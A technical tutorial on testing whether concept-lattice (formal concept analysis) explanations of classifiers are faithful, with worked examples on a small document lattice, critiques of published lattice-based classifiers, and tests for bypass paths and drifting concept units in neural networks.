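# Testing whether concept-lattice explanations are faithful to a classifier

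## Concept lattices and what it means for an explanation to be faithful

Formal concept analysis, which Rudolf Wille introduced in the early 1980s, groups objects by the attributes they share and orders the groups from general to specific. The resulting structure is called a concept lattice, and each group is a node in it. Some researchers build classifiers (programs that sort inputs into classes, such as documents into topics) around a concept lattice and use a node to explain each decision. For example, the explanation might be that a document is about space because it contains the words "earth" and "orbit". An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the classifier reached its decision, which is harder to check than whether the document contains those words.

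### A lattice of four concepts

The definitions below come from Ignatov's *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval* (2017), a tutorial that takes them from Ganter and Wille's textbook. A formal context is a table with a set G of objects, a set M of attributes, and a relation I that records which objects have which attributes. In the example, the objects are three training documents from the class Space and the attributes are three words. Parakal and Kuznetsov (2022) built a document classifier from contexts of this kind, with one concept lattice for each class.

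| Document | earth | orbit | launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | × | × | × |
| d2 | × | × | |
| d3 | × | | × |

Attributes must be yes-or-no. If the raw data contain numbers, such as word counts, the analyst first converts them with a scale (for instance, "occurs at least once"), and the lattice depends on the choice of scale.

Two derivation operators, both written with a prime, map between sets of objects (rows) and sets of attributes (columns). For a set A of objects, A′ is the set of attributes that every object in A has. For a set B of attributes, B′ is the set of objects that have every attribute in B. For example, {d1, d2}′ = {earth, orbit}, and {earth, orbit}′ = {d1, d2}. A pair (A, B) with A′ = B and B′ = A is a formal concept; A is its extent and B its intent. The pair ({d1, d2}, {orbit}) is not a concept, because d1 and d2 also share "earth".

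Applying the operators twice to a set of attributes B gives its closure B″, the set of all attributes shared by the objects that have every attribute in B. For example, the closure of {orbit} is {earth, orbit}. Every intent is the closure of some set of attributes, so one can find all the concepts of a small context by closing every subset of M. The eight subsets of the three words have only four distinct closures, so the context has four concepts.

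| Intent | Extent | Sets of words with this closure |
|---|---|---|
| {earth} | d1, d2, d3 | the empty set; {earth} |
| {earth, orbit} | d1, d2 | {orbit}; {earth, orbit} |
| {earth, launch} | d1, d3 | {launch}; {earth, launch} |
| {earth, orbit, launch} | d1 | {orbit, launch}; {earth, orbit, launch} |

One concept lies below another if its extent is a subset of the other's, or equivalently if its intent contains the other's. Here the order is a diamond, with {earth} at the top, {earth, orbit} and {earth, launch} side by side in the middle, and the full set of words at the bottom. The order is a lattice because any two concepts have a most general common subconcept and a most specific common superconcept. For the two middle concepts, these are the bottom and top concepts. Larger contexts can produce many more concepts, up to 2^n, where n is the number of objects or the number of attributes,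 whichever is smaller.

An implication A → B holds in a context if every object with all the attributes in A also has all those in B, that is, if A′ ⊆ B′. In the example, "orbit implies earth" and "launch implies earth" both hold, but "earth implies orbit" fails because d3 has "earth" without "orbit". The two valid implications follow from the fact that every document in the table has "earth", which makes {earth} the closure of the empty set. They are guaranteed only for these three documents. A fourth document containing only "orbit" would break "orbit implies earth" and enlarge the lattice from four concepts to six.

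### Faithful, plausible, accurate

Papers from 2026 still cite *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) when they define faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a system may have an added component that learned to write explanations from ones that people wrote. Its explanations will tend to sound right, but nothing guarantees that they reflect how the system made its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg also consider a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual grounds. In that situation, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

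"Earth and orbit" is such a plausible reason for the label Space that most readers would accept it even from a classifier that decided by document length. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore exclude human judgement of explanations from any test of faithfulness. Somebody able to judge whether an explanation matches the model would not have needed the explanation. They also exclude evidence that users do better with explanations than without. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust it and perform better, although the highlights have no connection with how the model decides.

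Kwuida and Ignatov (2021) write in *On Interpretability and Similarity in Concept-Based Machine Learning* that formal concept analysis supplies "plausible reasons for model prediction". They probably did not mean "plausible" in its technical sense of convincing to people, but that sense fits because an intent is a short list of attributes, which people find easy to follow whether or not the classifier uses them.

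Faithfulness also differs from accuracy, which is whether the label is correct. A faithful explanation of a wrong label has to describe the error. If a classifier puts a gardening article in Space because the article mentions earth, "it contains earth" is a faithful explanation even though it is a poor reason for the label. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore also exclude human-provided correct answers from the test, since these bring in ideas of what the model should do.

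Agreement with a surrogate is easier to mistake for faithfulness because it does involve the model. A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to imitate another model's outputs, and the usual measure, fidelity, is the share of inputs on which the two agree. Suppose rule A labels a document Space if it contains "earth", rule B labels it Space if it contains "orbit" or "launch", and both classify every training document correctly. Each rule is then a perfect surrogate for the other on that data, even though they have no word in common. They disagree on the gardening article, which contains "earth" but neither "orbit" nor "launch".

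Jacovi and Goldberg trace the use of fidelity to the "model assumption" that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They report this as a working assumption of the field without assessing it. It is doubtful that identical predictions imply the same reasoning, since programmers routinely write different procedures with identical outputs. High fidelity is therefore only weak evidence for a surrogate explanation, and weaker still if the inputs all resemble the training data, although low fidelity is good evidence against one.

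### Behaviour or computation

Recent definitions of faithfulness differ on what an explanation has to match. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, requires it to match the model's underlying reasoning process, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) likewise refers to internal workings. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, refer to the model's behaviour for a particular input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a fully behavioural test, in which a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs.

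Anyone with access to the inputs and outputs can apply the behavioural versions. Sun points out that a language model's decision process cannot be observed directly, so every measure of its faithfulness is a proxy. But the behavioural versions cannot distinguish two models that have the same outputs and different internals. Whether this matters depends on the explanation. "Because it has earth and orbit" mentions only words in the document, so behavioural tests can largely assess it. "Because the concept {earth, orbit} was active" refers to a part of the model, and outputs alone cannot show whether the decision used that part. Explanations from concept lattices are often of this second kind, so they need the stricter sense of faithfulness, which is accuracy about the computation that produced the output.

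In either sense, faithfulness comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg noticed that papers tended to refute explanation methods by counterexample. They expected this to continue indefinitely, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and loses information, so it will diverge from that reasoning on some inputs. They proposed grading faithfulness instead, either by model and task or by region of the input space, so that one could rely on an explanation method for some kinds of input and not for others. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts the graded view and adds that a check must be able to refute the explanation, since otherwise almost any explanation would pass.

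The argument for grading faithfulness by degree applies only when an explanation leaves something out. A classifier as small as rule A can be stated in full, and that statement is simply faithful. But an explanation that includes only one lattice node when several contributed to the decision is an approximation, so its faithfulness is a matter of degree.

In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" and restate it as the accurate attribution of causality to the model. They study text classifiers in which one component selects some words and another predicts from those words alone. Because the selected words are provably the predictor's only input, the literature had counted them as faithful explanations. But the selector can encode its own classification in the pattern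 of selection, for example by choosing words near the start of the text for one class and near the end for the other. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to recover the classifier's decision from this pattern, without the words. On film reviews it succeeded in 69 percent of cases for one such classifier and 54 percent for another, against 50 percent for guessing. They concede that this does not prove the predictors used the pattern, but it shows that the design allows it. A reader who takes the selected words at their ordinary meaning could therefore be badly misled.

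### Interpretable by design, or explained afterwards

An intrinsically interpretable model is one whose own parts serve as its explanation, such as a short list of rules or a linear formula with few terms. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run on the model after training. A system can have both kinds of explanation. Kwuida and Ignatov describe a classifier whose rules have the form "concept intent → class", which they count as intrinsically interpretable. They then compute a numerical importance for each attribute, which they count as a post-hoc explanation.

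Cynthia Rudin has argued that intrinsically interpretable models give more faithful explanations than post-hoc methods. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "inherently interpretable" is a claim until somebody verifies it, and that such models should face the same tests as any other. Their example is attention, a set of weights inside many language models. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in record of which words mattered, until several studies from 2019 cast doubt on that interpretation.

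The warning applies to concept lattices because they can be computed without the classifier. The calculation of the four concepts above used only a table of three documents. The resulting lattice accurately describes the training data, but it would be the same whether the classifier was rule A, rule B or a neural network with random weights. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* cites a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that a method explains nothing about a model if its explanations stay the same when the model's weights are randomised. A lattice computed from the data alone and shown beside a separate classifier's output fails that test by construction.

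A subtler risk is that closure can add words the classifier does not use. Suppose rule B labels d2 as Space because it contains "orbit". Every document that contains "orbit" also contains "earth", so {orbit} is not an intent, and the smallest intent containing it is {earth, orbit}. An explanation that must name a node of the lattice will therefore mention "earth", even though rule B does not use that word.

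Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, examine the reverse inference, from model to world, in which scientists train an accurate model, explain it faithfully and conclude that nature works as the explanation describes. They argue that this inference fails even when the model is perfectly accurate and the explanation perfectly faithful, because a model can predict outcomes without sharing the structure that produces them. For the same reason, a correct lattice of the documents is no evidence that a classifier trained on them is organised the same way.

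Deriving the lattice from the model instead of the data helps only partly. In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Xiong (2026) recovers concept lattices from embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent words. This is evidence about what the model encodes, but only a test that involves a particular output can determine whether that output depends on the encoded structure.

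### From an explanation to claims that can fail

An explanation such as "labelled Space because it has earth and orbit" is not yet testable, since "because" has several meanings. Shanklin and colleagues point out that any explanation consisting of selected input features can mean either that the prediction depends on those features or that they are enough to support it. They prove that standard measures of the two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the explanation's intended use should determine which claim to test. In American consumer credit, for instance, lenders must give the principal reasons for a refusal, and the official commentary requires that these "accurately describe the factors actually considered". A tester who does not state the claim beforehand can usually find a measure that the explanation passes.

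Suppose the explanation accompanies d1, which contains all three words. The table below gives each rule's output on d1 and on reduced versions of it.

| Words left in d1 | Rule A ("earth") | Rule B ("orbit" or "launch") |
|---|---|---|
| earth, orbit, launch | Space | Space |
| orbit, launch | not Space | Space |
| earth, launch | Space | Space |
| launch | not Space | Space |
| earth, orbit | Space | Space |

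The necessity claim is that the document would lose its label without the named words. Ablation tests this by removing or neutralising the words and measuring the change in output. Rule A passes if we remove both words together, but removing them one at a time shows that, of the two, only "earth" affects the label. Rule B fails because "launch" is enough to keep the label.

An explanation is sufficient if the words it names determine the label, whatever else the document contains. Counterfactual inputs that keep "earth" and "orbit" and vary the rest test this claim. Both rules pass the test, although the explanation describes neither well, because rule A never uses "orbit" and rule B never uses "earth". Sufficiency alone is a weak standard because a sufficient set of words remains sufficient when irrelevant words are added.

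Conversely, an explanation can quote one of the classifier's own rules and still fail the tests of necessity and sufficiency. In a small credit-scoring example from Kwuida and Ignatov, the classifier gives a negative rating to a middle-aged man with secondary education and a low salary. One of the rules that apply to him counts secondary education against an applicant. His education is not necessary for the result, because another rule, against men with low salaries, also applies. It is not sufficient either, because a different applicant with secondary education but a high salary also matches a positive rule, and the classifier leaves his case undecided. The classifier did use the education rule, so someone who ran only the first two tests would call a true statement about the classifier unfaithful.

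The remaining claim is that the decision passes through a named concept unit, a component of the model that supposedly stands for {earth, orbit}. An intervention tests this claim by changing the unit's internal value while leaving the document unchanged. A network might have such a unit and also a direct connection from the words to the output. Deleting "orbit" from d2 would then switch off the unit but also alter the signal on the direct connection, so either effect could explain a change of label. If the network still outputs Space when d2 is intact and the unit is forced off, the unit was not needed for that decision, however well the two words predict the label.

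## Classifiers whose decision rule is a concept lattice

Some classifiers calculate the label from the lattice itself, so they have no direct connection that bypasses the concepts. For these, a complete record of the calculation is a faithful explanation. But the record may list hundreds of concepts, so researchers tend to print a summary, which can be unfaithful. The lattice also does not describe the earlier step that produces the attributes, so the explanation can be unfaithful there too.

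### Hypotheses from positive and negative examples

Viktor Finn proposed the JSM method in the late 1970s and named it after John Stuart Mill, who had argued that if several instances of a phenomenon have only one circumstance in common, that circumstance is its cause or effect. The JSM method likewise looks for what the positive examples share, and discards anything that also fits a negative example. Finn stated it in mathematical logic, and researchers later recognised that its hypotheses are formal concepts. Ignatov reports that the method was used to date birch-bark documents from medieval Novgorod.

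A positive hypothesis is a non-empty intent of the positive examples that no negative example contains in full. Suppose the training data consist of the three Space documents and one negative example, the gardening article, which has "earth" but neither "orbit" nor "launch". The intent {earth} is then not a positive hypothesis, because the gardening article contains it, but the other three intents are. Negative hypotheses are defined the same way with the classes swapped. This example has none, since every Space document also contains "earth".

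A new document gets the positive label if it contains a positive hypothesis and no negative one, and the negative label in the reverse case. If it contains both kinds, the result is contradictory, and if it contains neither, the result is undetermined. *Dualization in Lattices Given by Ordered Sets of Irreducibles* (2015) points out that a document contains a positive hypothesis exactly when it contains a minimal one. The classifier therefore needs only {earth, orbit} and {earth, launch}, so an explanation can omit {earth, orbit, launch} without losing anything that affects a label.

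An explanation can be unfaithful if it leaves out the type of result. According to *A Meta-Learning Algorithm for Interrogative Agendas* (2023), a classifier may fall back on another method, such as majority voting, when both kinds of hypothesis apply or neither does. The fallback then determines the label, so an explanation that names only a hypothesis omits the deciding step. Stating which of the four results occurred and whether a fallback followed fixes this. The type of result is easy to misreport. Kwuida and Ignatov, for example, report the credit applicant with secondary education and a high salary as undetermined, but he matches a hypothesis of each kind, so his case is contradictory by their own definition.

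### Lazy classification

The number of hypotheses can grow exponentially with the size of the data. In *Fitting Pattern Structures to Knowledge Discovery in Big Data*, Kuznetsov (2013) remarks that so many dependencies explain the data no better than the data themselves do. He proposes lazy classification, which builds no lattice in advance and compares each new object with the training objects at prediction time. For documents, the classifier finds the words that the new document shares with one positive example, then checks whether any negative example contains all of them. If none does, the shared words count as evidence for the positive class. The classifier repeats this for every positive example and does the same for the negative class. It assigns a label only if all the evidence supports the same class. Other versions, such as the one in *Graphlet-based lazy associative graph classification*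 (2015), classify by a vote among the shared sets that pass the check.

Kuznetsov acknowledges that this slightly changes the definition of the classification, which also changes what a correct explanation looks like. Suppose a new document's only keyword is "orbit". It contains no hypothesis, so the JSM method leaves it undetermined. The lazy method labels it Space, because it shares {orbit} with d1 and the gardening article does not contain "orbit". The reason for the decision is {orbit}, which is not an intent of the four-concept lattice. The nearest node is {earth, orbit}, and an explanation that named it would include a word the document lacks. An explanation of a lazy decision should therefore show the shared words and the training document they came from.

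In *Lazy Classification with Interval Pattern Structures*, Masyutin, Kashnitsky and Kuznetsov applied the method to bank loans with 28 numerical attributes each. With so many attributes, the description an applicant shares with one past borrower is so specific that almost nobody else fits it, so nearly every comparison counts as evidence. They therefore compared each applicant with random groups of borrowers and tolerated a few counterexamples. With their best settings, they drew 10,000 random groups of 10 from 1,000 borrowers and allowed up to 3 counterexamples per 1,000 borrowers of the opposite class. They recommend lazy classification to banks partly because it supplies rules for each loan application. But each rule may be one of thousands that the classifier counted, and a second run would draw different groups. Checking such an explanation requires the random seed or the list of groups,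 as well as the number of rules supporting each class.

### The lazy document classifier

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Document Classification via Concept Lattices*, Parakal and Kuznetsov used 1,000 newsgroup documents in 10 classes of 100, training on 90 from each class and testing on the other 10. A keyword-extraction program reduced each document to the presence or absence of 96 keywords. The lattices, one for each class, ranged from 185 concepts (Food) to 986 (Technology). Their "lazy" classifier builds these lattices in advance but compares the test document with the concepts only at prediction time.

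For a test document with keyword set T, the score of a class with lattice L is

S(L) = (1 / |t(L)|) × Σ |B ∩ T| × |A|

where the sum runs over the concepts (A, B) in t(L) for which |B ∩ T| ≥ ½|T|. Each concept that meets this condition adds the number of keywords it shares with the document, multiplied by the size of its extent. The class with the highest score wins. The set t(L) contains the concepts of L with at most 20 counterexamples, where a counterexample is a training document from another class that has every keyword in the intent.

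This limit is much looser than the JSM method's limit, which allows no counterexamples. A concept that covers two Space documents and twenty documents from other classes still adds to the score for Space. A reader who sees only the concept's keywords would assume they are typical of Space, so an explanation should show the number of counterexamples beside the size of the extent.

The classifier labelled 64 of the 100 test documents correctly, but it is unclear which rule produced this result because the paper's formula and prose seem to disagree. The formula requires the overlap to be at least half the number of keywords in the test document, while the prose requires at least half the number in the concept's intent. Suppose the test document contains "earth", "orbit" and "launch". The concept {earth} shares one word with it. This is below the formula's threshold of 1.5, so the concept adds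 nothing, but it meets the prose's threshold of 0.5, so there the concept adds 1 × 3 = 3. On the four-concept lattice, the sum before division by the number of concepts is 11 under the formula and 14 under the prose.

The difference would be larger for documents with many keywords. If a document has twelve keywords, the formula excludes every concept with fewer than six, and the average intent in each class has between 3.5 and 5.8 keywords. The two rules could therefore give the same document different explanations and even different labels. The code would show which rule the classifier uses. Without it, a tester can run both rules on the same data and see which one reproduces the accuracy of 0.64.

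Under either rule, a concept can count even if the document lacks some of its keywords. For example, if a document contains only "earth" and "orbit", the concept {earth, launch} shares one word with it. That is half of the document's keywords and half of the concept's, so the concept adds 1 × 2 = 2 to the sum. If the explanation lists {earth, launch} as a reason, the reader will wrongly conclude that the document mentions a launch. Printing the shared words separately from the missing ones prevents this.

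### A scoring rule for the four concepts

A simpler rule avoids partial overlap and turns the example lattice into a complete classifier. It adds up the extent sizes of all concepts whose intent the document contains, and labels the document Space if the total is 5 or more.

| Keywords in the document | Extent sizes added | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| earth, orbit, launch | 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 | 8 | Space |
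| earth, orbit | 3 + 2 | 5 | Space |
| earth, launch | 3 + 2 | 5 | Space |
| earth | 3 | 3 | not Space |
| any set without earth | none | 0 | not Space |

The rule classifies a document as Space exactly when it contains "earth" and at least one of the other two words. A program could check for those words directly and give the same answers without using any concepts. A concept explanation is faithful here because the classifier actually performs the additions in the table. The complete explanation for the document with all three words consists of the sum 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 8, the four concepts that supplied its terms, and the threshold of 5.

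### Summaries of many concepts

Suppose the explanation names only the concept that added most to the score. For the document with all three words, that concept is {earth}, which added 3 of the 8 points. But a document that contains only "earth" scores 3 and is not labelled Space, so {earth} alone does not account for the label.

Kuznetsov and Parakal (2023), in *Explainable Document Classification via Pattern Structures*, ran into this problem on a larger scale. They replaced keywords with graphs that represent the meaning of each sentence, and they avoid the difficulty with partial overlap by counting a concept only if the document's graph contains its whole pattern. They also give a formula for how much each concept contributes to a document's score. For their 737 sports articles, they list only one concept per class, the one with the highest contribution in any test document. One of these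 had its highest contribution in a cricket article that the classifier labelled as football. They call this concept the reason for the error and give its contribution as 0.0303. They don't report the article's total score for football or its score for cricket, so a reader cannot tell whether it would have been labelled correctly without that concept.

An explanation could close this gap by listing concepts from the largest contribution down until their total exceeds the runner-up class's score, then giving the number and combined contribution of the rest. With the scoring rule above, it would list {earth} with 3 and {earth, orbit} with 2, which are together enough, followed by "two other concepts, 3 points". Several different lists may be enough, a complication that belongs with sufficient reasons. The formula must also match the code. Kuznetsov and Parakal's printed formula divides by the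 number of counterexamples, so it is undefined for a concept that has none. Their program presumably does something else, perhaps adding one to the divisor.

A tester should also measure the faithfulness of the explanation that people will see. Kumar (2026), in *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations*, found that evaluations of some concept explanations for neural networks relied on complex surrogates, so a method could score as highly faithful even though the simple explanation shown to users did not clearly lead to the model's output. The lattice equivalent would be to verify the full sum over 552 Space concepts but publish only one of those concepts.

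One can also simplify the classifier instead of shortening the explanation. Souissi, Boissier and Meddouri (2026), in *CNC-TP*, construct only a partial lattice that focuses on the most relevant concepts. If a classifier uses only ten concepts, a list of those ten describes the whole computation. Using fewer concepts may reduce accuracy, but the developer can measure by how much.

Combining contributions over a class causes a different error. Parakal and Kuznetsov's 2022 paper also describes a neural network that predicts edges between documents and concepts, and it ranks the concepts by their summed contributions over a class's test documents. The top concept for Space is {earth, put, space}, with a total of 6 over ten documents. Since no document can add more than 1, the concept contributed in at least six documents, but it may have contributed nothing in the other four. On the example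 lattice, {earth, orbit} adds 2 points to d1, 2 to d2 and none to d3, so the average of 1.33 is wrong for all three. An average can describe the classifier's general behavior, but an explanation of a single decision has to give the contributions for that document.

### Credit for single attributes

A list of concepts or hypotheses does not show how much each attribute matters. To measure this, Kwuida and Ignatov use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players, which they had first applied to hypotheses in *Interpretable Concept-Based Classification with Shapley Values*. One adds the object's attributes one at a time and credits each attribute with the change in the result when it joins. The Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For an attribute m of an object with n attributes, this is

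φ(m) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {m}) − v(S)]

where S ranges over all sets of the object's other attributes. The result v(S) is 1 if S contains a positive hypothesis and no negative one, −1 in the reverse case, and 0 otherwise.

The middle-aged man with secondary education and a low salary matches two negative hypotheses, {secondary education} and {male, low salary}. Adding "secondary education" changes the result unless "male" and "low salary" have both been added already, which happens in a third of the orders, so its value is −2/3. "Male" and "low salary" get −1/6 each, and "middle-aged" gets 0. The values add up to −1, the result for the whole object.

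These numbers are correct, but they do not show how the attributes combine. For the document with all three words, the same calculation on the scoring rule, with v equal to 1 for Space and 0 otherwise, gives 2/3 for "earth" and 1/6 each for "orbit" and "launch". The sizes are the same as in the credit example, but the logic is different. Secondary education alone triggers a negative hypothesis, and the man would still match the other hypothesis without it. "Earth" is not enough by itself, but every document labelled Space contains it. An explanation that gives Shapley values should therefore also include the matching hypotheses and a description of what v measures.

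Readers can also use the hypotheses to catch errors. In another example, Kwuida and Ignatov classify an aardvark as not a bird, and their text gives the largest value, −0.517, to its backbone. But one of the four negative hypotheses that the aardvark matches is "four legs" alone, and no attribute can have more influence than one that is a complete hypothesis by itself. The value must therefore belong to the four legs, which is consistent with its position in their list.

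### From raw data to attributes

All these explanations start from attributes that someone has already extracted from the raw data. In Parakal and Kuznetsov's experiment, the classifier treats two documents with the same subset of the 96 keywords identically, however different their texts. An explanation such as "it contains earth" can faithfully describe how the classifier uses the keyword without describing how the extraction program chose it. The choice of keywords can matter. For example, the network's top-ranked concept for the class Medical is {medical, wvnvms}, and "wvnvms" looks like part of a computer address in the newsgroup posts. An explanation can show the line of text in which each keyword occurred so that readers can notice such cases.

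Thresholds raise a similar problem. Suppose a document contains "earth" once and "orbit" five times. If a word must occur at least once to count, the document has both attributes and scores 5. If it must occur at least twice, the document has only "orbit" and scores 0. The explanation should therefore give the raw count and the threshold, and a tester should recompute the label with slightly different thresholds. Converting numbers to yes-or-no attributes loses information when it uses only a few cut-off points. Kuznetsov describes a scale that avoids this loss by including the attributes "at most x" and "at least x" for every value x in the data. The resulting lattice has the same structure as one built directly from numerical intervals.

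The gap is widest when a neural network produces the attributes. *Interpretable Image Classification Model Using Formal Concept Analysis Based Classifier* (2022) describes a system for recognising handwritten digits that its developers call a "glass box". Neural networks and a statistical procedure compress each image into a short list of numbers, and a lattice-based classifier then assigns the digit, with 97.38 percent accuracy across all classes. The lattice can show how the label follows from those numbers, but not what in the image produced them. Kuznetsov and Parakal's sports classifier has the same limitation. A neural network converts its sentences into graphs, and an error in that conversion can produce a pattern that the text does not support.

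For such systems, printing the extracted features next to the original image or sentence helps a reader spot obvious mistakes, but it does not explain how the features were extracted. The explanation should be presented as describing only the step from features to label. To support a claim about the image or text, the tester has to change the original input and rerun the whole system, including the network that extracts the features.

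## Neural networks built around a concept lattice

Some researchers build a concept lattice into a neural network, a model whose behaviour depends on numerical weights that a program adjusts during training. Kuznetsov and Parakal write that inherently explainable models can explain their predictions "by virtue of their construction". But a neural network's construction determines only which values can influence the label, and training determines how. If an explanation names a concept, a tester therefore has to check whether the label depends on the part of the network that stands for the concept, and whether that part still stands for it after training.

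### Tracing the paths from input to output

Each unit in a network combines the values it receives into a new value and passes it on. Tracing the connections between units shows whether information can reach the output without going through the concepts.

1. Draw a node for each input, each unit and the output, with an arrow wherever one value enters the calculation of another. Work from the code that makes predictions, because a published diagram may omit connections or include some that exist only during training.
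2. Mark the units that the explanation names.
3. Delete the marked units and look for any remaining path from the input to the output. Such a path is a bypass path, a route by which information reaches the output without passing through the units named in the explanation.
4. For each marked unit, list the inputs that can reach it, and note whether a fixed rule or training determines its value.

If there is no bypass path, the values of the marked units determine the output. Whether there is one depends on which units are marked. If an explanation names only one concept, the units for all the other concepts may provide bypass paths.

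For example, a network with four concept units could carry out the earlier scoring rule, with its threshold of 5. Each unit equals 1 if the document contains the unit's whole intent and 0 otherwise, and each active unit adds the size of its extent to the total. This network has no bypass path around the four units. A second network could also have a direct connection from the word "orbit" to the total that adds 2 whenever the word is present.

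| Words in the document | Total from concept units only | Total with the direct connection | Label from both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| earth, orbit, launch | 8 | 10 | Space |
| earth, orbit | 5 | 7 | Space |
| earth, launch | 5 | 5 | Space |
| earth | 3 | 3 | not Space |
| orbit, with or without launch | 0 | 2 | not Space |
| launch, or none of the words | 0 | 0 | not Space |

The two networks' labels match on every possible document, so comparing labels cannot distinguish them. Forcing the {earth, orbit} unit to 0 while each network processes d2, which contains "earth" and "orbit", does distinguish them. The total falls from 5 to 3 in the network without the direct connection, and d2 loses its label, while in the network with the connection the total falls from 7 to 5 and d2 keeps its label. The statement "d2 would not be labelled Space without the {earth, orbit} unit" is therefore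 true only of the network without the direct connection.

A bypass path means that the label could depend on something other than the named units, but the path has little effect if its weights are close to zero. Measuring this effect requires an experiment on the trained network.

### Units and connections copied from a lattice

In 2017 Kuznetsov and two colleagues proposed a neural network whose structure copies a concept lattice. Parakal's 2025 dissertation on interpreting machine-learning models, *Интерпретация моделей машинного обучения с помощью методов, основанных на соответствиях Галуа*, describes the design. The inputs are attributes, the hidden units are formal concepts, and the outputs are classes. The connections follow the lattice's covering relation, which links each concept to its immediate neighbours above and below. To keep the network small, the designers select concepts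 by measures such as purity and coverage. Parakal reports that these networks approached or matched standard ones on medical and credit data and were much more transparent.

A later version, FCA-CLNet, adds a step for data with many attributes. Kuznetsov and Zueva, in *Training Neural Networks Based on Formal Concepts* (2024), first group the attributes by meaning. In bank data, for instance, gender, marital status and number of dependents form a group called "client personal information". A clustering program then sorts the clients by their values within each group, and membership of each cluster becomes a yes-or-no attribute. They then select ten concepts from the resulting lattice that predict the class well on their own and use them as the network's hidden units.

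FCA-CLNet uses monotone concepts, which differ from the concepts defined earlier. An object belongs to the extent of a monotone concept if it has at least one attribute in the intent, and the intent contains every attribute that no object outside the extent has. In the example context, ({d1, d2, d3}, {earth, orbit, launch}) is a monotone concept, although only d1 contains all three words. An explanation that lists the intent of a monotone concept should join the attributes with "or", because a reader who assumed "and" would wrongly think that d2 contains "launch".

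According to Kuznetsov and Zueva, only the last hidden layer feeds the output, so no input can reach the output without passing through hidden units. But training penalises only wrong labels, so it can change a unit's weights to improve the predicted labels even if the unit then no longer matches its concept.

FCA-CLNet's hidden units use the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a unit stands for {earth, orbit} in the ordinary sense and receives only those two words, each coded 1 if present and 0 if absent. The unit might compute σ(10 × earth + 10 × orbit − 15) before training and σ(10 × orbit − 5) after training.

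| Document | In the extent of {earth, orbit}? | Activation before training | Activation after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 (earth, orbit, launch) | yes | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| d2 (earth, orbit) | yes | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| d3 (earth, launch) | no | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| new document (orbit) | no | 0.007 | 0.993 |

The trained unit's output doesn't depend on "earth", yet the unit still perfectly separates the training documents in the extent from the rest. The change can't be detected from the training documents because {orbit} and {earth, orbit} have the same closure.

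A tester should therefore compare each unit's activation with membership of its concept, first on the training data and then on new inputs. For each intent, the tester can list the smaller sets of attributes that have the same closure, then construct inputs that each contain only the attributes in one of those sets. For {earth, orbit}, this means a document containing only "orbit". The tester should also look for units that are active when the concept is absent, since the output weights can compensate for such a reversal without loss of accuracy.

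If a unit has changed, the developer can rename it to match what it now computes. Alternatively, the developer can freeze the weights leading into the concept units before training and train only the weights leading out of them. Every unit then keeps its concept, but the network may be less accurate.

Kuznetsov and Zueva did not report a comparison of this kind. They measured the weighted F1 score, which combines how many members of a class the model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class. FCA-CLNet scored between 0.79 and 0.86 on loan applications, compared with 0.74 for the best conventional method. It scored at most 0.76 on wine quality and 0.79 on breast-imaging data, where the best conventional methods reached 0.81 and 0.84. These results support their claim that a network of ten concepts can perform about as well as conventional models, but they do not show whether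 the ten units still represented their concepts after training.

### Predicted edges between documents and concepts

Parakal and Kuznetsov call the classifier based on their edge-predicting network "intrinsically interpretable". The network receives the keywords of two concepts, each as a list of 96 zeros and ones, and predicts whether an edge connects the concepts in the lattice diagram. It has six layers, with 192, 128, 64, 32, 16 and 1 units. Parakal and Kuznetsov trained it on pairs of concepts from the training data. To classify a new document, they treat it as another concept and have the network predict whether an edge connects it to each concept in the ten class lattices.

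The score of a class with lattice L is

A(L) = (1 / |L|) × Σ E(d, c) / (f(c) + 1)

where the sum runs over all concepts c in L. E(d, c) is 1 if the network predicts an edge between document d and concept c, and 0 otherwise. The number of counterexamples to c is f(c). The class with the highest score wins.

The label depends on the document only through the predicted edges, so the list of edges and the formula together explain the last step exactly. But a six-layer network predicts each edge from all 96 keywords of the document. An edge to {earth, orbit} could therefore depend on any other keyword, and the construction doesn't ensure that the document contains either word.

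In the example, the gardening article contains "earth", so f is 1 for the concept {earth} and 0 for the other three. If the network predicts edges from a document containing "earth" and "orbit" to the concepts {earth} and {earth, orbit}, the score is (1/2 + 1)/4 = 0.375. If the network also predicts an edge to {earth, launch}, the score rises to 0.625. An explanation based on these contributions would give {earth, launch} twice as much weight as {earth}, even though the document does not mention a launch.

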